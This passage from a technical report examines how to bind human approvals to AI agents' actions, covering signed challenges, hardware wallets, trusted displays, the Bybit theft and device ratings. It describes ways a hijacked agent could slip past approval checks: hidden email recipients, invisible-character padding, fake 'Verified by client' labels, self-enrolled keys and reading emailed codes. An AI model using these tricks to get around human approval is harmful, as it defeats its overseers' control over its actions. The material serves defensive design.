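Replay protection was also incomplete. In five mechanisms, an approval worked once in normal operation but worked again if someone restored an earlier copy of the session. The session holds the only record that the approval has been used, so restoring an earlier copy erases that record. A deployment service should therefore keep its list of used approvals somewhere that neither the agent nor the framework can roll back.

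None of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The researchers concluded this from reading each programming interface, not from a test. The records can't be verified because the runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags or true-or-false values, so anyone who can write to the database can change "false" to "true" without leaving a cryptographic trace.

A careful team can improve on these default behaviours by resuming sessions only from a trusted service and giving every approval its own nonce. To convince an outsider, the team would also have to add a signature from the approver's device.

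### Signing raw data with a YubiKey

One practical drawback of putting the digest in a WebAuthn challenge is that the checker needs software that supports WebAuthn. A PDF reader or a standard code-signing tool is designed to check a signature over the document itself, with no browser data around it.

A preview feature in the YubiKey's 5.8 firmware, announced in July 2026, produces signatures of that kind. The feature, an extension called previewSign, signs exactly the bytes it receives, according to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*. Software on the computer usually hashes the message first and sends the digest to the YubiKey. The signing key is separate from the login key and never leaves the device. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* cites Yubico's example of requiring a touch before an automated workflow can change a production database.

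The difference for an approval service is clearest in what the device signs:

- ordinary WebAuthn: Sign(authData ‖ SHA-256(clientData))
- previewSign: Sign(message)

The ordinary version includes the presence and verification flags in authData, but the raw version has no flags. A raw signature over "deploy build 4f2a to production" therefore looks the same whether or not the device required a touch.

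The draft specification deals with this by fixing a policy when the device creates the signing key. The policy has three possible values:

| Value | What the device requires before each signature |
|---|---|
| 000 | nothing |
| 001 | a touch |
| 101 | a touch and user verification |

The device must refuse to sign unless the person has met the key's policy, and nobody can change the policy later. Delitz explains that the signing key's own attestation also records the policy. A verifier checks that attestation and infers that a touch occurred, because a genuine device with this policy would not have signed without one.

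An approval service should require policy 101. Policy 000 is a deliberate feature, and *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024) lists "possibly unattended" security keys among the intended uses. Under the draft, a browser always requests at least a touch, but other software can communicate with the security key directly. If a compromised host could enroll a key with policy 000 on a device that allows it, an agent could sign approvals with nobody present.

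In the extension described in Yubico's developer documentation, *Class PreviewSignExtension*, the raw signature arrives inside the authenticator data of an ordinary WebAuthn response. The credential's own key signs that data, which includes the usual flags. A service that keeps the whole response can therefore show more directly which flags the device set when it produced this particular signature.

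An outside verifier who receives only the raw signature has neither form of evidence. According to Yubico, such a verifier needs the document, the signature and a public key. These show that the matching private key signed the document, but not that anyone touched a YubiKey, or even that a YubiKey was involved.

Yubico's privacy features widen this gap. The preview uses Asynchronous Remote Key Generation, which lets a service derive any number of new public keys from one original key without contacting the device. Outsiders cannot tell that two derived keys belong to the same YubiKey, which stops different organisations from tracking the owner of a digital identity wallet. But the attestation covers the original key, so an auditor has to connect that key to the derived key that verified the approval of build 4f2a. The auditor can do this by repeating the derivation, if the service has kept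 the random input it used. Yubico's instructions say there is no need to store this value, which is true for signing but not for such an audit.

The raw format also removes the protection that the challenge and page address provided, so the service has to put the nonce, approval identifier, purpose and expiry time into the message itself. If the reviewer signed only the hash of the build file, as in ordinary software signing, the signature would be equally valid for deployment to test or production and would never expire.

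The extension is not ready for this use. Yubico warns developers not to use the preview in production, because the extension and its algorithm will change. Delitz reports that, as of September 2026, no stable browser supported the extension and a fifth version of the draft was in preparation. An approval service built today should use the challenge method, which needs no new features on the device.

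### Payments and dynamic linking

Banks had to prevent approvals from fitting the wrong transaction long before the problem arose with AI agents. European rules on payment security, published in 2018, require *dynamic linking* for remote payments. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise the rules, the authentication code must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

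This is the same principle as the deployment digest, applied to two fields. That may be enough for a bank transfer, where the amount and recipient determine most of the harm, but no two fields do the same for a deployment. If the reviewer's approval covered only the build and the environment, an attacker could still switch on the database option. ASU's digest therefore covers every argument.

Dynamic linking also does not require evidence that would convince an outsider. A bank can compute a linked code from a secret it shares with the customer's card, so such a code, like one from an authenticator app, proves little in a dispute between the bank and the customer.

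Several newer systems extend these ideas to agents, and they differ in what the person commits to:

| System | What the person's response covers | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| dynamic linking | the amount and payee | depends on how the bank computes the code |
| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico | at least the presence of a person with the key | the decision itself only if the signature covers its details |
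| Agent Step-Up | every argument of one action | which action the device signed |
| AP2, with the buyer present | one finalised purchase | the purchase that the buyer signed |
| AP2, with the buyer absent | limits on a future purchase | the limits, and whether the purchase respected them |

Kaul, who leads identity work at IBM Consulting, describes the joint design from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine lets routine ones proceed. For a risky action, Auth0 sends the responsible person a request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and the person taps a YubiKey. Kaul suggests several uses, including production deployments.

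Kaul writes that the tap gives clear proof that a specific person authorised the action. That depends on whether the YubiKey signs the transfer details or only a random challenge, which the description doesn't specify. The Auth0 step uses CIBA, a standard that sends an approval request to a separate device. Kodathala and colleagues point out that CIBA produces a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it, and not a signature by the user over the details. If the tap is an ordinary login, only the providers' records link it to the $500,000 figure. A buyer should therefore ask whether the signed challenge contains a digest of the request, and whether the resulting token works for any other transaction.

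### Consent given in advance

All the methods so far assume that the decision is final before the person approves it. That assumption is harder to meet with agents, because much of their appeal is that they can act while their owner is asleep or busy.

The safest form of advance consent is to approve the exact action early. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes this for agents that sign documents and code. Before the agent starts, the operator registers the SHA-256 hash of the approved document through a channel that the agent cannot use. If the agent asks the hardware to sign anything else, the system refuses. Reviewers could do the same with build 4f2a by approving the full description in the afternoon and letting the agent deploy it at midnight.

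In tests of malicious instructions hidden in content that agents read, the complete system reduced the attack success rate from 18.1% to zero. The system included a language model that judged whether each request matched the operator's intent, but when the attacker gave a substitute document a plausible name, the model approved it in all 60 trials. The protection came from the hash or, if the operator had registered none, from asking a person. Because a trusted program may register the hash, the hash alone is not evidence of human approval. A company that needs such evidence should have the reviewer's device sign the hash.

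If the agent hasn't yet written the code or found the product, there is no exact content to hash, so the person can approve only limits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, records these limits in signed *mandates*. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate covers how they want to pay. Each can begin as an open mandate with constraints, such as a budget, and become a closed mandate once the purchase is final.

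A closed mandate does not always mean that a person approved the purchase. If the buyer is absent, the agent may authorise the purchase within the limits of the open mandate. Anyone checking the record therefore has to find out whose key signed each stage.

Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard and Google, combines the buyer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance. The buyer completes a biometric check before the agent can finish a purchase. The merchant, the card issuer and anyone resolving a dispute each see only the parts of the record they need. The record can show that a purchase stayed within the buyer's instructions, but not that the buyer would have chosen that product.

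The service's final check changes accordingly. For an exact approval, it asks whether the digest of the action m equals the signed digest h. For a mandate, it has to ask whether

C(m) = 1, used < N, spent + cost(m) ≤ B and now < expiry,

where C tests the fixed conditions, N is the maximum number of uses and B is the total budget. The signature protects these limits, but the service has to keep the running totals itself. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample software enforces a cumulative budget only if the developer stores and adds up past payments. Otherwise, with a $100 budget, two payments of $80 would both pass.

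The conditions must also depend on facts that the agent cannot invent. A mandate might allow deployments to the test environment if a build has passed its tests. If the agent reports the test results, it can satisfy the condition by lying, so the service should get the results directly from the testing system.

ASU allows only narrow standing permissions. When an approver ticks "allow similar", the gateway creates a *grant* and includes its digest in the signed challenge. The grant can leave open a capped amount or a short piece of text, but never the recipient, account, file path or web address. It also expires and applies to only one session and tool. Under these rules, a grant for build 4f2a could not cover build 9c01, since the build is neither an amount nor free text.

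Grants help or hurt depending on how carefully the person reads the first request. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack in which an agent with permission to send status emails used it to write to a new recipient. For a simulated approver who read requests but sometimes missed a changed address, offering a grant reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. For one who approved 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval also covered later uses. The error rates are assumed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

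When a reviewer consents in advance by signing a set of limits, the signature cannot provide approval binding for a build that did not yet exist, because the reviewer never received a request for it. If company policy requires a reviewer to approve each production deployment, such a mandate does not comply, however strong its cryptography. It might be enough for the test environment, where the policy could require only that someone set the limits.

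A reviewer may change their mind after signing but before the service acts. Someone who authorised a midnight deployment may learn at ten in the evening that the build has a serious fault, but their signature still verifies. The service therefore needs to let reviewers withdraw approvals, and it must check for withdrawals immediately before it acts. A short expiry time limits the damage if the reviewer learns of the fault too late to withdraw.

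## Showing the approver what is being signed

A digest ties the signature to one exact deployment, but the reviewer can't read a digest and relies on a sentence on a screen. The approval is meaningful only if that sentence accurately describes what the device signs. Security researchers call this requirement *what you see is what you sign*. Breckenridge and colleagues trace it to 1990s work on approving actions from untrusted terminals, where deceptive display software can trick people into signing something they didn't mean to approve.

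### How a real touch approves the wrong deployment

Suppose the reviewer has a security key without a screen, and the company has enrolled it properly. The key has a valid attestation and requires a PIN, and the service computes each challenge from the full deployment description. Malware controls the reviewer's laptop:

1. The malware asks the service to deploy build 4f2a to production, and the service returns the challenge for that request.
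2. The malware displays a page that reads "Deploy build 4f2a to test".
3. The reviewer reads the page, agrees, enters the PIN and touches the key.
4. The key signs the production challenge, and the response passes every check.

Reading the page more carefully would not have helped, because the malware wrote the page. Printing the digest there would not have helped either, because the key has no screen and the reviewer could not have compared the printed digest with the one the key was about to sign.

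Breckenridge and colleagues classify the channel from the reviewer to a screenless key as insecure. Software cannot operate the key's touch sensor, but a touch conveys only agreement. Such a key can prove to the service that it is genuine, but it cannot convey the reviewer's decision.

### Which screens and buttons are enough

Breckenridge and colleagues classify displays by whether they are trusted and whether they are *private*, meaning that the attacker cannot read them, or *exposed*. They divide trusted inputs, which software cannot operate, into *confirmations*, such as a button that only lets the person say yes, and *keypads*, on which the person can enter any message.

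Each cell below gives the device-to-approver channel, then the approver-to-device channel, using the labels introduced earlier. "Fails" marks combinations that cannot support approval binding.

| Display | Untrusted input | Trusted confirmation | Trusted keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted, exposed | ins, ins (fails) | ins, ins (fails) | ins, auth |
| untrusted, private | conf, ins | conf, ins | conf, auth |
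| trusted, exposed | auth, ins (fails) | auth, auth | auth, auth |
| trusted, private | sec, ins | sec, auth | sec, auth |

A screenless key is in the top row, under "trusted confirmation". It would pass if a keypad replaced its touch sensor, because the reviewer could then enter the decision instead of agreeing to whatever the host displayed. It would also pass if it had a trusted screen, because pressing the button would then confirm a request the reviewer had seen.

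A private screen passes with any input because it makes approval by code possible, subject to the earlier caveat about partial overlays.

Ordinary phone screens are vulnerable even when the operating system is uncompromised. Accessibility services, which phone agents commonly use to operate other apps, can read any app's window and tap buttons, including "approve". An app can also imitate another app's screen pixel for pixel, and attackers can easily forge the sender of a text message or email.

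### The Bybit theft

In 2025, attackers used a false display to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The exchange kept part of its holdings in a *cold wallet*, whose signing keys stay off the internet. This wallet was a *smart contract*, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, that carried out a transaction only after three of six named people had signed it. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

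On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers approved what they believed was a routine transfer to one of its internet-connected wallets. Bybit (2025) said that day that an attack had "masked the signing interface" and that the company had lost over 400,000 ETH and stETH, a related token, worth more than $1.5 billion. Other estimates are closer to $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

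The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's account of its investigation with the security firm Mandiant. According to Safe, the attackers started by compromising a Safe developer's laptop and hijacking session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account. The tokens let them bypass multi-factor authentication, and they could then change the code that Safe's website sent to its users.

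*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports the findings of Sygnia, which investigated the theft for Bybit. The attackers altered the website's code on 19 February and removed their changes two minutes after the theft. Sygnia found traces of the altered code on all three signers' machines. *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (The Block, 2025) reports that Sygnia found no evidence that Bybit's own infrastructure was compromised.

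#### What the signers saw and signed

The altered code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what it did when a Bybit signer approved a transfer:

1. It saved a copy of the intended transaction.
2. It replaced the transaction with a malicious one and sent that to the signer's wallet.
3. After the signer approved, it put the original details back but kept the signature on the malicious transaction.

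Rivas and colleagues infer that the next signers also saw the intended transfer on Safe's website. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said in a livestream that the web address was correct and the page showed the right transaction, but that the data changed on its way to his Ledger hardware wallet.

The malicious transaction differed from an ordinary transfer in several fields:

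| Field | Ordinary ETH transfer | Malicious transaction |
|---|---|---|
| to | the recipient's address | a contract written by the attackers |
| value | the amount of ETH | 0 |
| data | empty | a call to a function named "transfer" |
| operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a *delegatecall* |

A delegatecall runs another contract's code as if it belonged to the wallet, so that code can change the wallet's records. Bybit's wallet stored the address of its controlling program in one of those records. The attackers' "transfer" function replaced that address with the address of their own program and moved no money. From then on, the wallet ran their program, which let them take all its funds.

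#### What the hardware wallets could show

A hardware wallet has its own screen, so Safe's altered website could not control what the signers' wallets displayed. The signers could in principle have noticed the substitution on those screens, though this would have been easier on some wallets than others.

The signers were approving a message in the EIP-712 format, which lets a wallet display named fields instead of raw bytes. Rivas and colleagues tested similar messages on a Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet that supports the format, and its screen displayed the fields. A wallet without that support requires *blind signing*, in which the owner approves data that the device cannot show in readable form. Rivas and colleagues did not have the screens that Bybit's signers saw, so their comparison shows only what such wallets could display.

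The signer would have had a difficult task even if the wallet had displayed every field. EIP-712 does not require a wallet to decode an instruction nested inside the data field, where the attackers had put theirs. A wallet that did decode it might have displayed the reassuring word "transfer". The clearest warning was in the operation field, where a 1, meaning delegatecall, had replaced the usual 0, but Bybit had approved a similar delegatecall for a token transfer in January.

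Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* quotes Zhou as saying that he "didn't check fully" the transaction details on his Ledger device. He received an emergency call about the theft 30 minutes after signing.

#### Which parts of the approval were genuine

Most of the parts that a verifier would check were genuine:

| Part of the approval | Genuine? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| signatures | yes | CertiK reports that the attackers obtained three valid signatures |
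| people | yes | authorised signers approved the transaction, including Zhou |
| match between signatures and action | yes | the wallet checked the signatures against the transaction it carried out |
| wallet program before the transaction | yes | Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reports Safe's finding that nobody had compromised the smart contract |
| request on the website | no | Safe and Sygnia both found that attackers had altered the code |

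In the terms used for build 4f2a, the decision claim failed because the signers intended a different transaction. A digest could not have prevented this, since the signatures correctly covered the malicious transaction. Whether approval binding failed in the formal sense depends on what the wallets displayed. If a signer's wallet displayed the whole malicious transaction, the signer received that request and approved it, even if they did not read or understand it.

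Requiring three people also provided less protection than it appeared to, because all three relied on the same altered website and a single compromise deceived them all. A company that requires two reviewers for a production deployment should check whether both depend on the same server for the text they read.

#### What changed afterwards

Safe changed the server that passes transactions between signers so that it rejects any proposal whose signature does not match the transaction details. Rivas and colleagues tested the new version and confirmed that it blocks the specific attack of attaching a malicious signature to the original transaction.

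The check does not make the website a trusted display, because attackers who control the page could submit the malicious transaction with a matching signature and still show the next signer a harmless transaction. The check also runs on the server that collects signatures, so it cannot stop attackers who already have enough signatures from submitting the final transaction to the blockchain themselves, as they did at Bybit.

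Rivas and colleagues recommend limiting what the wallet's contract can do. Bybit needed only to move ETH and tokens, but its contract could run arbitrary code. A contract limited to those transfers would have had no delegatecall to exploit, and a hardware wallet could have displayed each request in plain language. They also suggest an independent service that checks each transaction against fixed rules before it goes ahead.

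The same approach suits deployments. If the approval app on the reviewer's device accepts only a fixed set of fields, it can display all of them and reject any request that contains something else. The reviewer then never has to approve an instruction that the app can't fully display.

### Screens that the host does not control

Banks faced the same problem when malware began to alter online payments. One response was a standalone card reader with its own keypad and screen, such as Barclays' PINsentry. In signing mode, the customer inserts a bank card into the reader and types in the PIN and the payment details. The card computes a code from those details, and the customer copies the code into the bank's website.

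Malware can display a false page, but it cannot change the details inside the reader. If it redirects a payment to another account, the code will not match, and the bank can reject the payment. The customer doesn't have to trust the computer's screen as long as they take the account number from a reliable source such as a paper invoice.

That condition is easy to miss. A fake page could tell customers to "enter security number 40718826", when 40718826 is the thief's account number. Customers who treat the digits as a meaningless code will authorise the payment themselves. Typing is also practical only for short decisions. The reviewer could enter "4f2a" and "production", but the full description of the deployment also contains a 64-character file digest, which is impractical to type.

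Other designs display the decision so that the person only has to confirm it. One example, the *Zurich trusted information channel*, was presented in 2008 as a defence against malicious software and attackers who intercept communications. Breckenridge and colleagues group it with devices that give the person a channel that bypasses a compromised computer. Research on *trusted paths* pursued the same goal within ordinary computers by connecting the person directly to a small piece of trusted code.

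#### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation brought a trusted screen to phones. An app could pass a message to the phone's trusted execution environment, which displayed it without relying on Android. The secure hardware then signed the message together with a hash of what it had displayed.

The service could have sent the text "Deploy build 4f2a to production" and later checked that the signature covered those words. Malware that controlled Android could have blocked the request, but it could not have changed the text the reviewer saw. The signature would also have been evidence of what the screen showed, which an ordinary passkey signature does not provide.

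The feature is now deprecated, which Breckenridge and colleagues attribute to low adoption and high maintenance costs rather than a security flaw. They urge phone makers to offer a confirmation screen drawn by secure hardware, because app developers have no equivalent on current Android phones or iPhones.

Their own phone app, Countersign, has to rely on the operating system instead. On Android, it blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen and checks that its window is active and unobscured when the reviewer approves. The service separately checks that the app and Android are genuine. But the secure hardware receives only confirmation that a fingerprint matched, not a record of what was on the screen. Malware that took over Android after those checks could show the reviewer one request and have their fingerprint unlock a signature on another.

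#### Hardware wallets

A hardware wallet avoids much of this dependence because its screen is on a separate device where the agent cannot run code. On Ledger's Flex and Stax models, the secure element that holds the keys also controls the touchscreen directly. The reviewer can compare the request on the wallet with the one on the laptop and refuse to sign if they differ.

The screen's usefulness still depends on the wallet's app, which could show "Deploy build 4f2a to production" or only a 64-character digest. A reviewer who sees only the digest would need a second trustworthy device to recompute it from the request. *Clear signing*, the alternative to blind signing, means showing the transaction itself in readable form.

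### When the attacker chooses the words

A trusted screen can display a request accurately and still mislead the reviewer if the request contains text that the agent chose. Kodathala and colleagues tested several such attacks. An agent can push the harmful part of a command off the screen with thousands of invisible characters or name a field "Verified by client" so that it looks like a statement from the approval system. It can also exploit software that displays two different actions identically.

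All three attacks worked against a form-based prompt in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced byte-for-byte identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. Developers who follow the MCP specification would use a different mode for sensitive requests, so these results mainly concern those who use the form anyway.

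The sample approval card for AP2, the payments protocol discussed earlier, shows the buyer a payee name that the merchant chooses. The signed conditions identify the payee by an ID instead, so two payees could look the same to the buyer even though their signed IDs differ.

To prevent these attacks, Kodathala and colleagues have the ASU gateway write the approval card from the exact action it will carry out. The card follows six rules:

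- It puts text in quotation marks and gives each value's type, so that two different actions never look the same.
- It makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values and warns the reader that it has done so.
- It keeps field names chosen by the agent in a separate section, where they can't pass for the gateway's own labels.
- It lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title.
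- It flags commands that contain code to run.
- It hides the agent's explanation until the reader opens it, and labels the explanation as untrusted.

In one example, an agent used 3,000 blank characters to hide a command that downloads and runs a program. The card replaced the blanks with a short marker showing how many there were, which brought the command back into view.

These rules would also help with build 4f2a. Suppose the agent requests a production deployment and adds a note that reads "Environment: test". A poorly designed card might show the note beside the real settings. ASU's card would name production as the target and keep the note with the other text the agent supplied.

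### What the display experiments found

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the card helps when an agent describes its action falsely. The approvers were language models or simple programs that imitated a person's decisions, and no people took part.

The first experiment used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing whether malicious instructions can hijack an agent. In each of 609 cases, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked but requested a different action. The simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. When it saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the card, 3% succeeded, all involving actions that the policy allowed without approval.

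This approver compares the entire card with the correct action and never misses a difference, so the 3% figure is a best case. The figure shows that the card contained the information needed to detect the attacks, but a person might not notice that information.

Other simulated approvers show how much depends on the reader:

| Simulated approver | What it saw | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
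| compares the request with the task | the agent's description | 54% |
| compares the request with the task | ASU's card | 3% |
| believes the agent's explanation | ASU's card with the explanation | 54% |
| believes the agent's explanation | ASU's card without the explanation | 5% |

When an approver believed the agent, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. A company could therefore leave the explanation off the approval screen and let the approver read it elsewhere.

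Showing only part of the action also let more attacks through. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked changes, 20% of attacks got through when the screen showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed the full card. The agent described its actions honestly in this comparison. The attacks that got through exploited details missing from the smaller screen, such as an extra email recipient. As in the test of standing permissions, this approver's error rates are assumptions.

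#### Language models as approvers

Some agent products already let a language model approve actions in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones meant to look suspicious. Each model received every request in three forms: the agent's description, a card with the agent's explanation, and a card without it.

The models refused 30% of the malicious requests with only the description and 98% with the card. Every model improved with the card, and even the weakest refused 90%.

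One request shows why the difference was so large. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to an address that the attacker controls. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which leaves out the extra recipient, but refused it when they saw the card, which lists both recipients. No approver, however capable, could have detected the copy from the description alone.

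The card was less effective when the agent had substituted a plausible value in plain view. The models refused 88% of those requests, compared with 100% of requests with hidden recipients, false descriptions or padding. An approver who is shown the actual values in a request may still not notice that one of them is wrong.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had replaced the contents of messages and files with text such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the card but not in the description. The models cited this text in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

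The placeholders explain little of the card's success against attacks. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a missed attack, the models would still have caught 92%.

Unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent, the models did almost equally well with and without the agent's explanation on the card. This is encouraging for automated review but does not show how people would respond. A tired reviewer might read the agent's short, friendly summary and skip the list of fields above it.

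### Why a second device made no difference in these tests

Kodathala and colleagues also compared ASU's card on a phone with the same card on the agent's own computer and found that the phone added no measurable protection. The results matched in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 comparisons using scripted attacks. The other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions, which the computer version did not.

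This result is consistent with the proof that no protocol can work through a compromised host alone, because the experiments tested a weaker attacker that compromised the agent but not the computer's display. Both approvers therefore saw an accurate card, and moving it to a phone could not make it more accurate.

If malware also controls the computer's screen, it can replace the card or answer the request itself. The phone's card remains accurate as long as the phone is secure. Kodathala and colleagues therefore recommend a second device when the computer may be compromised. They also recommend one when someone else will need to verify the approval later, because the phone also provides the signature.

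The Bybit case shows why a second device is not enough by itself. Zhou had one, and the altered website did not control its screen, but he did not fully check the transaction there. For build 4f2a, the reviewer's device should display the complete decision in words the reviewer can understand. The reviewer should treat what that screen shows as the request and the laptop's version as background. Kodathala and colleagues have not tested whether people read a request more carefully when it appears on a separate device.

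## Choosing a device that meets the requirements

Few devices can display a complete decision, accept an answer that software cannot fake and prove where their key is stored. Breckenridge and colleagues rated ten devices and methods against the two conditions that their theorem sets for a trusted device. A strong rating means that the condition is met even if the approver wants to delegate, and a weak rating means that it is met only if the approver is honest. The table combines their two entries for Ledger wallets, which got the same rating.

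| Device or method | Guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a bank token with a screen and keypad | strong | it shows the action and signs only after the owner enters a PIN on its keypad; its key is attested and encumbered |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | strong | the agent can neither change the screen nor operate the buttons; the endorsement key is attested and encumbered |
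| Countersign phone app | strong | the service checks the app that draws the screen, each signature needs a biometric, and the key is attested and encumbered |
| bank card in a handheld reader | weak | the key is not encumbered, because a customer can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
| screenless FIDO2 security key | neither | it has no trusted display |
| World app, which holds a World ID | neither | it has no trusted input, because a tap on the phone's screen is enough to confirm |
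| push-approval app such as Duo Mobile | neither | its key is unattested, so the agent may have enrolled its own |
| code-generating app | neither | it has no trusted display or input, and the agent can copy its secret at enrollment |
| code sent by text or email | neither | the agent can read the code and type it in, and there is no key to attest |

The World app and the push-approval apps each lack one required property, which their makers could add in software. The World app can compare a live selfie with the owner's stored image, but its proof does not record whether it did. Under a draft World specification, the phone's secure hardware would sign a record of whether a biometric check took place. If a service required that record along with World's existing evidence about the app and phone, the researchers would rate World strong for actions registered with it in advance.

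Duo Mobile does not meet the requirements even in its strictest configuration, which requires a biometric and turns off text messages, phone calls and passcodes. A service that trusted Duo to check attestations, display requests accurately and report the answers honestly could reach the strong guarantee on Android. But it could not verify any of this itself and would have no proof to show a third party.

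One-time codes need replacing. After the researchers reported their spending-cap attack to Circle, the wallet provider, the company added a warning to its documentation telling users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. The advice is sensible, but an agent that found stored email credentials or an open browser session could still get the code.

### How far to trust the ratings

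The researchers rate their own system alongside competing products, so a buyer should look at how they reached each result. The World and Duo apps are closed-source, so the researchers worked from public material and filled gaps with assumptions that favoured those products. For example, they assumed that Duo's app signs what it displays. Their description of the Talisman cites Wultra's own product documentation.

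Countersign was tested on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, and its service checked the real attestation chain each time. The tests show that the design works on ordinary devices, but they do not measure how well it resists attack. The phone app has a single "strong" rating for both Android and the iPhone, although on the iPhone, unlike on Android, the guarantee depends on an assumption that the service cannot check.

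The list is not exhaustive. OneSpan's *Digipass FX2* describes another bank token that shows the amount, recipient and account number on a trusted display and ties the signature to them. A buyer would still need evidence that the token's key is attested and encumbered before rating it the same as the Talisman.

### Countersign from enrollment to approval

Countersign is a small program. Leaving aside supporting code, it has about 1,000 lines for the service and about 150 for each of its three apps. At enrollment, each app relies on its platform's own form of attestation:

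- **Android:** The service checks the key's certificates and Google's verdict on the app and operating system. The app puts the key in the phone's dedicated security chip if there is one, and otherwise in the trusted execution environment.
- **iPhone:** The service checks the App Attest key, then uses it to verify the separate signing key that requires a biometric.
- **Ledger:** The service checks the endorsement key, which the wallet has signed with a device key created in the factory, and confirms that the Countersign app is using it.

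Ledger also lets a company add its own certificate when the wallet generates the endorsement key. A company could use that certificate to mark the wallets it has inspected and issued, so that the service rejects a genuine wallet bought elsewhere.

Approval works in much the same way on all three devices:

1. The service sends the text "Deploy build 4f2a to production, request 8813".
2. The app displays the text.
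3. The reviewer scans a fingerprint or face on the phone. On a Ledger, they press both buttons of the Nano X or hold a control on the touchscreen of the Flex or Stax.
4. The device signs exactly the text it displayed, and the service checks the signature against its own copy of the request.

Signing the text itself makes the result easy to audit, because an auditor can read what the reviewer approved without reconstructing a digest. But the signature covers only what the screen shows, so the text should include the build file's digest.

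If Countersign had replaced the emailed codes in the researchers' attacks, a hijacked agent could at most have made a request appear on the owner's device. The owner could still have approved it carelessly.

### What the service can verify on each device

| What the service needs to know | Android | iPhone | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| does every signature require a physical act? | yes, the secure hardware attests to the biometric rule | the app says so, but the hardware does not attest to it | the app requires a press, and the signature identifies the app |
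| is the app genuine? | yes, from Google's verdict and the key's certificate | yes, from App Attest | yes, from the app's hash in the signature |
| is the operating system intact? | Google's verdict supports this at each approval | no evidence | the certificates show that the device is genuine |
| is the screen private? | no, accessibility software can read it | no | yes, it is on a device where the agent cannot run code |

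The iPhone provides no evidence about its operating system, which also weakens its biometric rule. If someone enrolled a jailbroken iPhone, altered software could create a signing key with no biometric rule and falsely report that the key had one. The agent could then approve deployments by itself. On Android, the service would detect from the key's certificate that the rule was missing.

The Ledger version has no biometric, so a press shows only that someone had the unlocked wallet. The wallet's PIN is therefore the main protection against a colleague who picks it up. The app's code enforces the press, so someone has to review that code and give the service the hash of the approved version.

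Each update to a Ledger app changes the app's hash. One of Ledger's two signing schemes adds the hash to the message, so the service only has to accept the new hash. The other derives the signing key partly from the hash, so an update produces a new key that the service must enroll.

A company can also install its own certificate authority on its wallets, which lets it load new apps without asking the owner. This makes updates easier, but anyone who stole the authority's private key could load a malicious app the same way. The service would detect the replacement only if it checked the app's identity at every approval as well as at enrollment.

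Screen privacy matters less for this design than the other properties. Countersign pairs the trusted screen with a biometric or button that software cannot operate, so reading the request does not help an agent approve it. A private screen is useful mainly when the request is confidential.

### What a tap on a security key proves

Yubico claims much more for its screenless keys than the "neither" rating suggests. In March 2026, Yubico and Delinea, an access-management company, announced a system in which a person uses a YubiKey to sign a *role delegation token* before an agent can continue. They describe the token as proof that "a specific, physically present human approved a specific action", such as a production deployment. Kaul says that a tap ensures that the approver is present, that nobody can replay the approval and that it belongs to a verified identity. When it launched the YubiKey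 5.8, Yubico (2026) said organisations needed "dynamic verification of human intent".

Much of this is justified if the company verifies each key's attestation, enrolls its owner carefully and uses a fresh challenge every time. Yubico and Delinea also acknowledge that a key cannot evaluate policy or enforce access by itself, so they combine it with Delinea's software.

Whether Yubico's claim about a "specific action" holds depends on where the reviewer reads the request. Suppose the agent runs on a workstation, but the request to deploy build 4f2a arrives on a separate company laptop where no agent can run code. The reviewer reads the full request there, plugs in the security key, enters the PIN and touches the sensor. The key then signs a challenge computed from that request. If the laptop has not been compromised, the claim holds because the reviewer has seen and approved the deployment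 that the signature covers.

In this arrangement, the laptop and the key together act as the trusted device, and the laptop provides the display that the key lacks. Kaul's design could work this way, because it sends the details of the action directly to the decision maker through a separate channel. The design gives much less protection if the decision maker opens the message on the computer the agent controls.

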